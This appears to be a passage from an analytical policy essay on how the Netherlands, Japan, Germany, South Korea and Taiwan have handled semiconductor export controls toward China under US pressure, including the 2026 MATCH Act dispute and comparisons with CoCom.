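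One of those changes came in September 2024, when the Dutch government began to license the older immersion machines itself. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, cited growing security risks. In practice, ASML now applied to The Hague instead of Washington. This had little to do with how many machines China could buy, and the company expected no effect on its results. The change is some of the best evidence that the Dutch care who makes the decision, because a government that cared only about ASML's revenue would have gained little from it, unless it planned to approve sales that Washington would refuse.

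The extension of April 2025, to certain measuring and inspection equipment, was cheap too. ASML again expected no additional effect on its business.

### Japan's 23 items and the law that came before

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry announced its list on 31 March 2023. The 23 items include machines for cleaning silicon wafers, depositing material, heating, lithography, etching and inspection, so they affect more companies than the Dutch rule does. The minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan was fulfilling its responsibility as a technological nation to contribute to international peace.

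Japan's licence requirement applies to every destination, but companies can use simpler procedures for 42 friendly countries and regions. China is not one of them, so each sale there needs its own licence. The Japanese government thus followed the norm of non-discrimination in the rule's wording but not in its procedure. The neutral wording also had a practical advantage, because a rule that names no target is easier to defend at the World Trade Organization, where China asked the goods council in April 2023 to examine the agreement between Washington, Tokyo and The Hague.

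Japan's concern with economic security predates the October 2022 controls. In 2010, during a dispute over islands that both countries claim, China held up rare-earth shipments to Japan. In 2020 a panel of the governing Liberal Democratic Party called for an economic security strategy, and parliament passed the Economic Security Promotion Act in May 2022. The act covers supplies of essential goods, the safety of infrastructure, support for advanced technology, and secrecy for sensitive patents. In December 2022 the government's new National Security Strategy called China Japan's "greatest strategic challenge".

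Officials in Tokyo therefore held the relevant beliefs before the January understanding, and probably before the heaviest American pressure. But the act contains no controls on chipmaking equipment. One of the panel's main ideas was "strategic indispensability", which meant making other countries unable to do without Japanese products. That gave Japan at least as much reason to keep selling machines to China as to stop. Japan's general distrust of China made an export control acceptable, but American policy better explains why the control took this form in 2023.

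Japan's chipmaking equipment industry survived the controls. Tokyo Electron, its largest company, earned about half its revenue in China in the quarter to June 2024, a year after the controls began. Chinese factories were buying many machines for making older kinds of chips, which the controls did not cover. If Japanese officials foresaw this, the loss they expected from the controls (L) was much smaller than Tokyo Electron's total Chinese sales would suggest.

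### Threats from Washington and Beijing

The most direct evidence of coercion is a July 2024 Bloomberg report that American officials had told allies they might use the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology, if companies such as Tokyo Electron and ASML kept giving China access to advanced equipment. The Dutch and Japanese governments both tightened their rules that September. In December the United States expanded the foreign direct product rule for equipment but exempted both countries.

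A material explanation predicts both the order of events and the exemption, which rewarded governments that had adopted similar controls. This is weaker evidence about the 2023 understanding, because the explicit threat became public 18 months later. But Dutch and Japanese officials already knew how Washington had used the rule against Huawei's suppliers in 2020, so they did not need an explicit threat to know it could be used again.

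Part of the penalty for refusing to adopt controls was a loss of jurisdiction, because American officials would then decide which licences to grant. Dutch and Japanese officials who cared about sovereignty therefore had a reason to give in, since adopting their own controls was the best available way to keep those decisions for themselves.

Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had also threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it further restricted sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota had privately told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to critical minerals. Dutch Prime Minister Dick Schoof said in August that his government was taking ASML's economic interests into account in its talks with Washington. But Peter Wennink, who had recently retired as ASML's chief executive, told the Dutch radio station BNR that ideology, not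 facts, drove the chip dispute. ASML stood to lose from new controls, which is a reason to treat his view with some care.

In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. American officials had earlier indicated that Nexperia would have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape the affiliates rule. The Dutch government denied acting on American orders. It suspended the measure in November, after China had blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory and carmakers had begun to run short of chips.

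Dutch intelligence findings make it unlikely that threats alone explain the Dutch controls. In April 2023 the AIVD called China the greatest threat to the country's economic security. In February 2024 the AIVD and its military counterpart reported that Chinese state hackers had put malware on a network of the Dutch armed forces. These findings came too late to explain the January 2023 understanding, but the agencies reached them through their own investigations.

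Wendt's test is whether controls outlast the pressure behind them. When the Trump administration began to let Nvidia sell China better chips in 2025, neither the Netherlands nor Japan dropped its own controls in response. But US pressure over equipment had continued. According to Mastanduno, Trump administration officials negotiated with both governments in early 2025 about stopping ASML and Tokyo Electron staff from maintaining machines in Chinese factories. Wendt's test therefore cannot yet show whether the two governments believe in the controls or are complying with US pressure.

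### What CoCom's quarrels suggest

CoCom is a useful comparison because its members had better reasons to cooperate than American allies have now. The Soviet Union was a more immediate threat to most of them than China is today, and it was a much smaller part of the world economy, so they lost less by cutting it off. Mastanduno finds that the allies still mistrusted one another, broke the rules and resented American methods. Some of them also wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc, so CoCom remained a "gentlemen's agreement" rather than a treaty. The unpublished understanding of 2023 is similarly informal.

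Allied governments already disagreed about China in the 1950s. For several years they embargoed China more strictly than the Soviet Union. Britain and Japan both wanted to trade with China, and in 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions, followed by Japan and others.

The controls also grew. In the late 1970s the Pentagon listed critical technologies in fifteen broad areas, including computer networks, sensors and advanced optics. It had come to worry less about the products the Soviets could buy than about their ability to design and make their own. One influential report argued for controlling even ordinary computers, because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. American officials then pressed the allies to adopt the longer list. Today's controls have been extended from lithography machines to their components and maintenance for much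 the same reason.

The worst disputes began when Washington applied its law to companies in allied countries. In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, including firms that merely used American technology under licence. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver, and Reagan gave way within five months. A court in The Hague also rejected Washington's claim of jurisdiction over a sale by Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, and ordered it to deliver equipment meant for the project. The European governments had contracts and gas supplies at stake, so the dispute was not purely about principle. But Dutch objections to this kind of American law clearly predate ASML's business in China, since ASML did not exist until two years after the ruling.

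Japan had a harsher experience after American analysts noticed in 1987 that Soviet submarines had become much quieter. Investigators found that a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian company Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could produce better propellers. Japan tightened its export law that year, and in 1988 Congress banned imports from the Toshiba subsidiary for three years. Japanese officials had broken no promise themselves, but they learned how quickly Congress could punish a Japanese company for what Washington considered lax enforcement.

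Allies can agree that a country is dangerous and still argue over who bears the cost of export controls and whose law applies, so a Dutch dispute with Washington is poor evidence that the Dutch see no threat from China.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. It would give allies with large chip equipment industries 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced machines in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies itself, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The bill would cover more deep ultraviolet machines than existing rules do. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, writes in *US-China tech rivalry* that companies that disobeyed would lose access to American components and intellectual property.

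In 2024 American officials could threaten the allies with the foreign direct product rule and then offer an exemption in a bargain. The act would leave them much less to offer, because Congress would have set both the standard and the deadline.

The Dutch government first tried to reassure the United States. It joined Pax Silica in June partly to convince Congress that it was a reliable partner, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, called Dutch export checks extremely robust, as ANP's *Sjoerdsma heeft vertrouwen in toezicht op export chiptechnologie* (2026) reported. Later that month he went to Washington to discuss the bill, the second such visit by Dutch ministers in a short period, and came away mainly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

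Sjoerdsma's language hardened in November, after supporters of the bill moved to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, which would make it very likely to become law. He told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", as translated in Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). He said his first priority was to separate the two bills. Stan reports that if this failed, Sjoerdsma would ask the Trump administration not to enforce the law.

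In Paris on 2 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and objected that it was unilateral and reached beyond American jurisdiction, according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). He planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 meeting in Miami. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) adds that he considered existing agreements sufficient to deal with American concerns. On 4 December he announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

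The Dutch also won European support. After a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that allies should agree on controls and not impose them on one another, according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML's China business* (2026). Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reported that he called European controls effective and said there was "no leakage". Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at the meeting, according to a Politico report repeated in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Šefčovič's remark about agreeing on controls is close to a textbook statement of a norm. It accepts that the allies should control exports to China but objects to how Washington wants to make them do so.

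In early December the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But the 8 December text of the defence bill still includes the softened version. The Centre for European Reform wrote the next day that the measure could still fail through lack of support or a veto by Trump. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week.

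Japan would face the same deadline, and IO+ names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron among the companies that could suffer. Yet the Japanese government appears not to have campaigned publicly as the Dutch did. It is less free to quarrel with Washington because its relations with Beijing deteriorated after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested in November 2025 that Japan's armed forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*, report that China has since restricted exports of dual-use goods to Japanese firms. In September 2026 China also began to demand deposits of up to 99.2 percent on imports of a Japanese chipmaking chemical.

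Balance-of-threat theory can explain Japan's restraint, since a government that fears China more will take more care not to offend the United States, which protects it. Fear of further Chinese retaliation would also give Japanese officials a reason to say little in public, because openly supporting the bill would anger Beijing and openly opposing it would anger Congress. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of what they think about the bill.

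### Sovereignty and ASML's revenue

Dutch objections hardened in 2026 even though ASML expected China's share of its sales to fall, so Dutch policy does not simply follow the company's dependence on China. The table compares that share with the Dutch government's actions and the likely cost of each measure. Most of the figures come from ASML's annual reports and statements, but the 2025 share comes from Stanciuc, and the estimate for the MATCH Act comes from IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

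| Year | China's share of ASML's revenue | Dutch decision | Likely cost to ASML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12% | Lets the licence for an extreme ultraviolet machine lapse | One sale of about $150 million, and any later ones |
| 2023 | 26% | Requires licences for newer immersion machines | With American rules, 10–15% of sales to China |
| 2024 | 36% | Takes over licensing of older immersion machines | None expected |
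| 2025 | Nearly a third | Adds measuring and inspection equipment | None expected |
| 2026 | About 20% (expected) | Campaigns against the MATCH Act | Up to $9 billion in sales |

The cost of each measure predicts Dutch behaviour much better than China's share of ASML's sales, since The Hague cooperated with Washington when that share was at its highest. The measures the Dutch accepted affected 10 to 15 percent of ASML's Chinese sales, or roughly €0.7 billion to €1.1 billion at 2023 levels. The MATCH Act could cost several times as much, and the Dutch are fighting it, as the industrial-interest argument would predict.

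The $9 billion figure is probably too high, because it is close to everything ASML earns in China. *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) reports that JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because of the act. Ten percent of ASML's expected 2026 revenue would be about €4.4 billion, still far more than the earlier controls cost.

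Dutch talk of sovereignty has not tracked financial interests in the same way. Schreinemacher refused to copy the American rules in a year when China provided only 14 percent of ASML's revenue. The 2024 decision to take back licensing brought ASML no obvious financial gain. Since 2022, ministers from three quite different cabinets have insisted that the Netherlands decide for itself, which suggests a settled view rather than one politician's conviction. The principle seems real, but the government has put more effort into defending it as the cost has risen.

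Sjoerdsma mixes the two arguments. He said that the bill goes "way too far", which is an objection to its scope. An objection based on sovereignty would apply even if the bill covered a single machine. Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026) reports that he complained especially that the bill covers technology that cannot make AI chips. He also told either Darroch's outlet, DutchNews, or the Dutch press it follows that companies decide for themselves where they export.

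 That is a defence of commerce, and it is not quite true of ASML, which needs a Dutch licence to ship its best machines.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, also argues that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, and Dutch and European officials have repeated this argument. Yellen's Treasury made a similar case in 2021 without having ASML's revenue to protect, so people can hold this belief without sharing ASML's commercial interest. But when ASML or the Dutch government makes the argument, it is hard to tell whether belief or interest is behind it.

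Comparing who makes a rule with how much it costs shows what evidence is missing.

| | Limited cost to ASML | Large cost to ASML |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague agrees and issues the rule | Dutch rules of 2023 and 2025 | No case so far |
| Washington imposes the rule | American rule of October 2023 | MATCH Act |

If sovereignty matters most, the Dutch should object to both rules in the bottom row. If revenue matters most, they should object to anything in the right-hand column, whoever issues it. Both explanations predict opposition to the MATCH Act, so the present campaign doesn't show which is right. The Dutch response to the American rule of October 2023 is better evidence. They criticised the rule and then took over the licensing, which supports the sovereignty explanation, although this response was far milder than the one in 2026.

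A control that was negotiated but expensive would supply the missing case. The Centre for European Reform recommends that European governments reject the act and seek a deal with Washington on China instead. If The Hague then agreed to stop servicing machines in China, without compensation and no longer under threat of the act, revenue could not explain its earlier resistance. If it refused the same restrictions when they were only requested, the talk of sovereignty would look more like a defence of ASML's sales.

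The softened version in the defence bill could provide the opposite case if it spares most of ASML's business but keeps the 150-day deadline and the American claim to jurisdiction. A government concerned mainly with revenue would then have little reason to keep lobbying Congress, while one concerned with sovereignty would still want the deadline removed.

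## Why Germany, South Korea and Taiwan responded differently

Germany, South Korea and Taiwan all have companies that China would struggle to replace and that rely on American technology, but their similar positions in the supply chain did not lead to similar policies. By March 2025 Germany had imposed controls on a short list of chipmaking items, South Korea had changed its law but had not used the new power it created, and Taiwan had been restricting its chip industry's dealings with China for more than twenty years. Fear of Chinese retaliation explains much of the German and South Korean caution, and the military threat from China explains much of Taiwan's strictness. Differences in legal powers explain the form of the controls better than their timing.

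### Eleven German chokepoint firms

*A Chip War Made in Germany* (Germann, Rolf and colleagues, 2024) identifies eleven German companies that are chokepoints for China in their own right, because Chinese companies make little or nothing comparable. Most accounts of the chip industry mention German companies only as suppliers to ASML. The eleven come from a 2021 survey by CSET, the Georgetown think tank. Siltronic is the world's fourth-largest producer of silicon wafers. Vistec has over 90 percent of the market for chipmaking machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons instead of light. Japan added such machines to its control list in 2023, while another German maker, Raith, went on selling them to China.

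Washington's power over such companies depends on what Germann and colleagues call techno-dependency, a foreign firm's reliance on the United States for facilities, suppliers, customers or know-how. A highly techno-dependent company has a lot to lose if American officials order it to stop a sale, so it should comply and might even leave China before being told to. Some Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese firms appeared to do this, but German ones did not.

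The trade figures that Germann and colleagues compiled for 2022 do not support the obvious explanation for the different responses, which is greater reliance on Chinese customers.

| Exporter | Chipmaking-equipment exports to China | Share of its equipment exports |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | $0.93 billion | 25.8% |
| Japan | $8.93 billion | 28.7% |
| Netherlands | $2.45 billion | 14.7% |
| South Korea | $1.60 billion | 51.3% |
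| Taiwan | $2.19 billion | 34.4% |

Germany and Japan each sent about a quarter of their equipment exports to China, and Japan's were worth nearly ten times as much. The customs categories include silicon wafers as well as machines, and South Korea's share probably includes shipments to Korean-owned factories in China. Neither problem is likely to change the comparison between Germany and Japan much.

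### How Merck, Siemens and SÜSS MicroTec responded

Germann and colleagues examined three of the eleven companies in detail, partly because all three publish enough data.

| | Merck | Siemens | SÜSS MicroTec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role in chipmaking | Specialty gases and materials | Design software | Tools for aligning and cleaning photomasks, the templates for circuit patterns |
| Ties to the United States | 64% of long-term assets, 29% of facilities | 43% of long-term assets | 15% of invested capital; 6% of purchases from North America |
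| China's share of revenue | 13% | 12% | About a third |

Merck, which is separate from the American drugmaker of the same name, counts YMTC and SMIC among its customers, although both are on the Entity List. It is investing in a new site for chip materials in the Chinese city of Zhangjiagang, even though a company with most of its assets in the United States might be expected to withdraw from China. It also plans to rely less on raw materials from outside China, especially American ones.

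Siemens entered the chip-design software market in 2017 by buying an American company, Mentor Graphics, so American law applies directly to that business. The company's dispute with Washington concerned other engineering software. In 2022 journalists revealed that two Chinese distributors had resold Siemens products to universities with military ties. Siemens replied that the software was not under sanctions and that it had not known about the ties. It kept both distributors until the United States put them on the Entity List in June 2023.

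In 2023, German officials began examining SÜSS MicroTec's exports to China more strictly, which delayed its deliveries. The company complained that the law had not fundamentally changed. Germann and colleagues suspect that American pressure led to the stricter checks. SÜSS MicroTec has since expanded its factory in Taiwan. It attributes the expansion to demand from AI, and producing there also avoids the need for a German export licence. The company has also been looking for replacements for its American suppliers.

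According to Germann and colleagues, all three companies complied with the wording of American law while working around its purpose. "Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of this conduct, since any prudent company might replace a supplier that a foreign government could cut off. The evidence is strongest for Siemens, which kept its distributors after the press reported their military links. SÜSS MicroTec fits the argument least well. Germann and colleagues describe the three firms as equally techno-dependent, but SÜSS MicroTec has little capital in the United States. It depends on the country mainly for technology, some of which it acquired by buying American companies.

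### Infineon, the carmakers and secondary exposure

Germann and colleagues attribute this behaviour to secondary exposure, which is a firm's vulnerability to China through its domestic customers' business there rather than its own sales. All three companies supply Infineon, the world's leading maker of car chips. Infineon earned 32 percent of its revenue in China and 12 percent in Germany in 2023, and its car-chip business provides about half of its total revenue. German carmakers such as Volkswagen also depend heavily on the Chinese market.

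A German toolmaker with few Chinese customers would lose little directly if it stopped selling to China. But Beijing might retaliate against German carmakers, which would then buy fewer chips from Infineon, and Infineon would buy fewer tools. China's law against foreign sanctions allows it to restrict companies that support discriminatory measures, or even seize their assets.

Germann and colleagues offer this explanation only as a "potential solution" to the puzzle. Their evidence maps which companies supply which, but it doesn't show managers at Merck, Siemens or SÜSS MicroTec weighing the carmakers' interests in any decision. SÜSS MicroTec makes a third of its sales in China, so it hardly needs the carmakers' interests as a reason to stay there.

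Japan also fits the explanation poorly. Its carmakers are exposed to China too, and Toyota privately warned the Japanese government about retaliation, yet Japan restricted equipment a year before Germany did. Worries about cars may narrow or delay controls, but they do not always prevent them. Comparing the eleven German firms would test the explanation better, since firms with few ties to carmakers should be more willing to leave China if it is right.

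The same article suggests a simpler explanation. Because of China's anti-sanctions law, advisers tell German companies to make sure they can show that American regulators forced them to stop a sale. A company that withdraws early loses that defence. Siemens's decision to wait for the Entity List fits this advice, and it would have made sense even if Germany had no car industry.

### Change through trade

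The main rival explanation based on ideas is *Wandel durch Handel*, or "change through trade", the belief that commerce with authoritarian states gradually changes their politics. Allen and Goldston call it a central principle of German foreign policy since the 1970s. It resembles the "capitalist peace" that Bode and colleagues found in American speeches. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 badly damaged this belief. In July 2023 the German government published a China strategy that promised to review export control lists and take military-civil fusion into account. On 17 July 2024 it added chipmaking equipment to its national list.

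An ideational explanation predicts this order of events: a belief loses credibility, the government adopts a new doctrine, and policy follows. However, Germany remained reluctant to follow American policy after faith in trade had lost much of its influence. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked Berlin to stop Zeiss from sending optical components to China, and that the German government hesitated. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes Germany as sceptical of the trade-offs of following American policy even though the EU had hardened its view of China. If faith in trade had been the main obstacle, this reluctance should have faded with it.

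German officials told Allen and Goldston that they adopted the July 2024 controls to align with American controls. Japan, the Netherlands and several other EU members had already acted by then, which made it harder for Beijing to single Germany out. The old belief that trade would liberalise Chinese politics may help explain why Germany was unprepared to act in 2022, but American pressure and fear of Chinese retaliation explain the next two years better. The belief also doesn't explain the companies' behaviour, since Merck is unlikely to be investing in Zhangjiagang for the sake of political change.

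Since November 2025, when the EU added chipmaking equipment and advanced chips to its common control list, German exporters have needed licences for those goods whatever the German government prefers. But the German government, like those of other EU members, still decides each application and can approve every one.

### South Korea's factories in China

South Korea has much more at stake in China's chip industry than Germany does. According to Allen and Goldston, Samsung and SK Hynix invested more than $20 billion in factories in Xi'an and Dalian in 2020 and 2021. In 2022 about 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China, although those customers included foreign companies such as Apple that assemble products there.

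Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China need American machines, so the October 2022 controls threatened to leave them with ageing equipment. Washington at first exempted foreign-owned plants, then gave the two companies indefinite waivers on 9 October 2023. *Control shift*, an article from that month, reports that the South Korean government had secured the waivers to protect its companies' interests.

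The waivers lasted less than three years. On 29 August 2025 the Trump administration called them a "Biden-era loophole" that put American companies at a disadvantage, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole* (2025). BIS said it would license equipment to keep the factories running, but not to expand or upgrade them. A Federal Register notice (2025) removed the Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung and SK Hynix from the waiver programme, along with the Dalian plant that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. Annual licences with quantity limits replaced the waivers at the end of 2025, according to Nam's *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026).

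SK Hynix then tried to use a large investment in America to win an exemption, but this was evidently not enough. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two memory factories in New York, and argued that higher production in Dalian would help to pay for them. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August, but that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, still opposed sending more American tools to expand Chinese capacity. In early December Solidigm gave up its option to lease the New York site, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* in *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026).

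*Global Times* had already urged South Korean chipmakers in November to resist American pressure. Lee (2026) notes in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Beijing has an obvious interest in dividing the allies, but thinks the complaint raises a fair question about whether Washington has considered the companies' losses.

The industrial-interest argument predicts both South Korea's search for exemptions and its reluctance to write its own controls. In December 2024 Washington applied the foreign direct product rule to South Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, because South Korea had no equivalent controls. A Korean rule against the same sales would add little to security and would give Beijing a reason to punish South Korea. Seoul's main gain would be the power to grant licences itself. The Dutch government wanted that power enough to take over the licensing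 of older ASML machines, whereas South Korea seems content to let Washington take the responsibility. Wonho Yeon accordingly recommends "increased (but quiet)" coordination with the United States in the title of a chapter for a CSIS collection (2023).

Seoul is much less hesitant to restrict technology that could help a competitor. The American Semiconductor Industry Association says that South Korea has often used its law against industrial leaks to stop transfers to China, even when they had no link to weapons. In September 2024 police arrested two former Samsung employees accused of stealing secrets worth a reported $3.2 billion for a Chinese chipmaker. South Korea restricts know-how that could create a rival and protects profitable sales, which is strong evidence for the industrial-interest explanation.

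### The missile-defence dispute and changes of president

South Korea has recent experience of Chinese retaliation. In July 2016 it agreed to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system that China considered a threat to its security. Beijing stopped group tours to South Korea and closed most of the Chinese supermarkets of Lotte, the Korean conglomerate that had provided the site. It largely spared South Korean chips, which Chinese electronics factories needed.

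Lotte's supermarkets had nothing to do with missile defence, so a South Korean government considering chip controls has reason to fear for companies outside the chip industry. This is the same mechanism as Germany's secondary exposure, but in South Korea there is a documented case of it. Allen and Goldston also attribute South Korea's caution to fear of retaliation and dependence on exports. The fear of retaliation is a belief, but it mostly follows from material conditions and past events, so it gives little support to an ideational explanation.

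Changes of president in South Korea offer a better test of political ideas, because its conservatives usually favour closer alignment with Washington and its progressives put more emphasis on good relations with Beijing. Policy has not followed that division. South Korea stayed out of the sanctions on Russia over Crimea in 2014, under the conservative Park Geun-hye, but joined the export controls on Russia in March 2022, under the progressive Moon Jae-in. Washington had exempted countries with similar controls from its foreign direct product rule for Russia, and South Korea received the exemption only after agreeing to take part.

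Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, succeeded Moon in May 2022. At Camp David in August 2023, he agreed with the American and Japanese leaders to cooperate on technology and economic security. If presidents' ideas decided chip policy, South Korea should have adopted controls like Japan's during his term. It made only the legal change of August 2024, which an opposition-majority parliament had passed.

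In December 2024 Washington again indicated that South Korea could earn an exemption by adopting equivalent controls, this time against China. Seoul had not done so by March 2025, most likely because the Chinese market is far larger than the Russian one. But Yoon declared martial law the day after the American announcement and parliament soon suspended him, so those three months are a poor test of any theory. His progressive successor, Lee Jae-myung, took office in June 2025, less than three months before Washington announced the end of the waivers. Any policy change since then could be a response to Washington rather than a result of Lee's own views.

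### Taiwan's restrictions on China and the listing of Huawei

Taiwan began to restrict its chip industry's dealings with China long before the United States asked it to. Guidelines from 2002 limit Taiwanese chipmakers' investments in China. Amendments to Taiwan's security laws in 2022 created a list of core technologies, including manufacturing processes at 14 nanometres and below, and required people who work on them to seek approval before travelling to China. American pressure after October 2022 cannot explain these rules, because they already existed. Balance-of-threat theory explains them well, since China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force.

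The rules had gaps. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a component made by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip, although TSMC had officially stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. The American government opened an investigation and, in January 2025, tightened its rules for foundries.

In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its entity list. According to AFP's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei, SMIC to export blacklist* (2025), the trade administration cited arms proliferation and other national security concerns. The two companies were among 601 new entries, which brought the total to 10,844. WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025) reports that officials drew mainly on the lists of the UN Security Council and "friendly countries". China has a veto in the Security Council, so Huawei's entry almost certainly came from the American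 list.

Taiwan was the first American ally to publicly list China's leading chip companies. The timing suggests pressure more than identity, because the listing came eight months after the Ascend discovery. TSMC also stood to lose little business, since American rules already barred it from making chips for Huawei. Identity could also explain the decision, since Taiwan copies the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists despite being shut out of the group, as a government might do to show that it belongs among responsible states.

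Washington can also influence Taiwanese companies without going through the government in Taipei. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that after new American rules took effect on 19 November 2026, TSMC began to halt some orders at 16 nanometres and below from Chinese customers without American licences. This would leave most Chinese designers with older 28- and 40-nanometre processes.

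### The silicon shield as interest and identity

Taiwan also limits what TSMC may do in friendly countries. A law passed in 2025 lets the government reject or cancel overseas investments that harm national security or the economy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*. The government planned to use the law to enforce an "N-1" rule, under which TSMC could use its newest manufacturing process only in Taiwan and the previous generation abroad. In December 2025 a deputy science minister told parliament that the government now followed an "N-2" principle, the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS reported. That would keep TSMC's foreign factories two generations behind, which Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* estimates at two to four years.

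These limits matter most for the United States, where TSMC is building factories. A simple balance-of-threat argument would not predict them, because the United States is Taiwan's protector and China is its adversary. Taiwanese officials explain the limits by the "silicon shield", the idea that the world's need for Taiwanese chips protects the island from attack.

The shield could work in two ways, with opposite implications for export controls. China might hold back because it needs the chips itself, in which case Taiwan should continue selling them to China. Or the United States might defend Taiwan because American companies need the chips, in which case Taiwan should keep the most advanced production at home. Taiwan's restrictions on China and on TSMC's foreign factories fit the second version. Both are material arguments about dependence. Nobody has tested whether either would prevent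 a war.

The idea has also become part of how Taiwan describes itself. People call the chip industry *huguo shenshan*, roughly "the sacred mountain that protects the nation". In 2021 President Tsai Ing-wen said the "silicon shield" protected Taiwan and others from attempts by authoritarian governments to disrupt supply chains. This language makes it hard for a politician to defend moving the industry abroad, however strong the strategic case. Krebs and Jackson describe this kind of constraint.

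Washington tested this when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led the trade talks, said on television in February that Taiwan had refused, according to Focus Taiwan's *Moving 40% of Taiwan chip production to U.S. 'impossible'* (2026). Lutnick's plan had raised fears that the United States was trying to make Taiwan expendable, according to CFR's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* says his approach reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States, but suggests that closer ties between American and Taiwanese companies could strengthen the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry.

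TSMC nevertheless announced another $100 billion of investment in the United States in July 2026, and the Taiwanese cabinet promised to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reported. Moving some production abroad while keeping the newest at home suits a government that wants both American goodwill and American dependence on Taiwan, but it also suits one that is protecting a national symbol.

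The N-1 rule cannot help distinguish between these motives because it requires almost no sacrifice. heise online's *Now official* points out that TSMC already kept its newest process in Taiwan. An American offer of a binding defence guarantee in return for the newest process would be a stronger test, but Washington has not made one. A government interested only in security should consider such an offer seriously, while one attached to TSMC as part of the nation might refuse it.

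### What each government has the legal power to do

Legal capacity is a third kind of explanation. Governments may want similar controls but lack the legal powers to adopt them. Allen and Goldston compare governments' powers to control four things: listed goods, named buyers, end uses, and services such as technical help. The table shows each government's powers in March 2025.

| Government | Listed goods | Named buyers | End uses | Services |
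|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Can act alone, single out a country and reach goods made abroad | Entity List | Weapons of mass destruction; advanced chip production in China | Same uses |
| Netherlands and Germany | Can add items alone under EU law | Only through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
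| Japan | Can add items alone | List for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction |
| South Korea | Since August 2024, can add items agreed with a smaller group of states | List based on UN sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction |
| Taiwan | Has its own lists, one of which restricts 12 categories of equipment for China | Entity list | Weapons of mass destruction | None in its export control law |

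China had broader powers than any American ally. It could restrict exports to a single country, apply its controls to goods made abroad, list foreign companies, and control any use that threatened its "national interests".

These differences explain much about the form of the controls. Germany and the Netherlands had no equivalent of the Entity List, and EU sanctions require every member's agreement, so both countries wrote lists of equipment. Until August 2024, South Korean law allowed controls only on what bodies such as the deadlocked Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed, which explains the lack of Korean controls before then.

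Legal powers explain much less about when each government acted. Germany and the Netherlands had the same power under EU law, but the Dutch controls took effect ten months earlier. South Korea had not used its new power seven months after gaining it. Taiwan already had an entity list before it added Huawei. Allen and Goldston themselves conclude that a lack of legal powers cannot fully explain why allies did less than the United States, and that enforcement capacity and willingness to act also matter.

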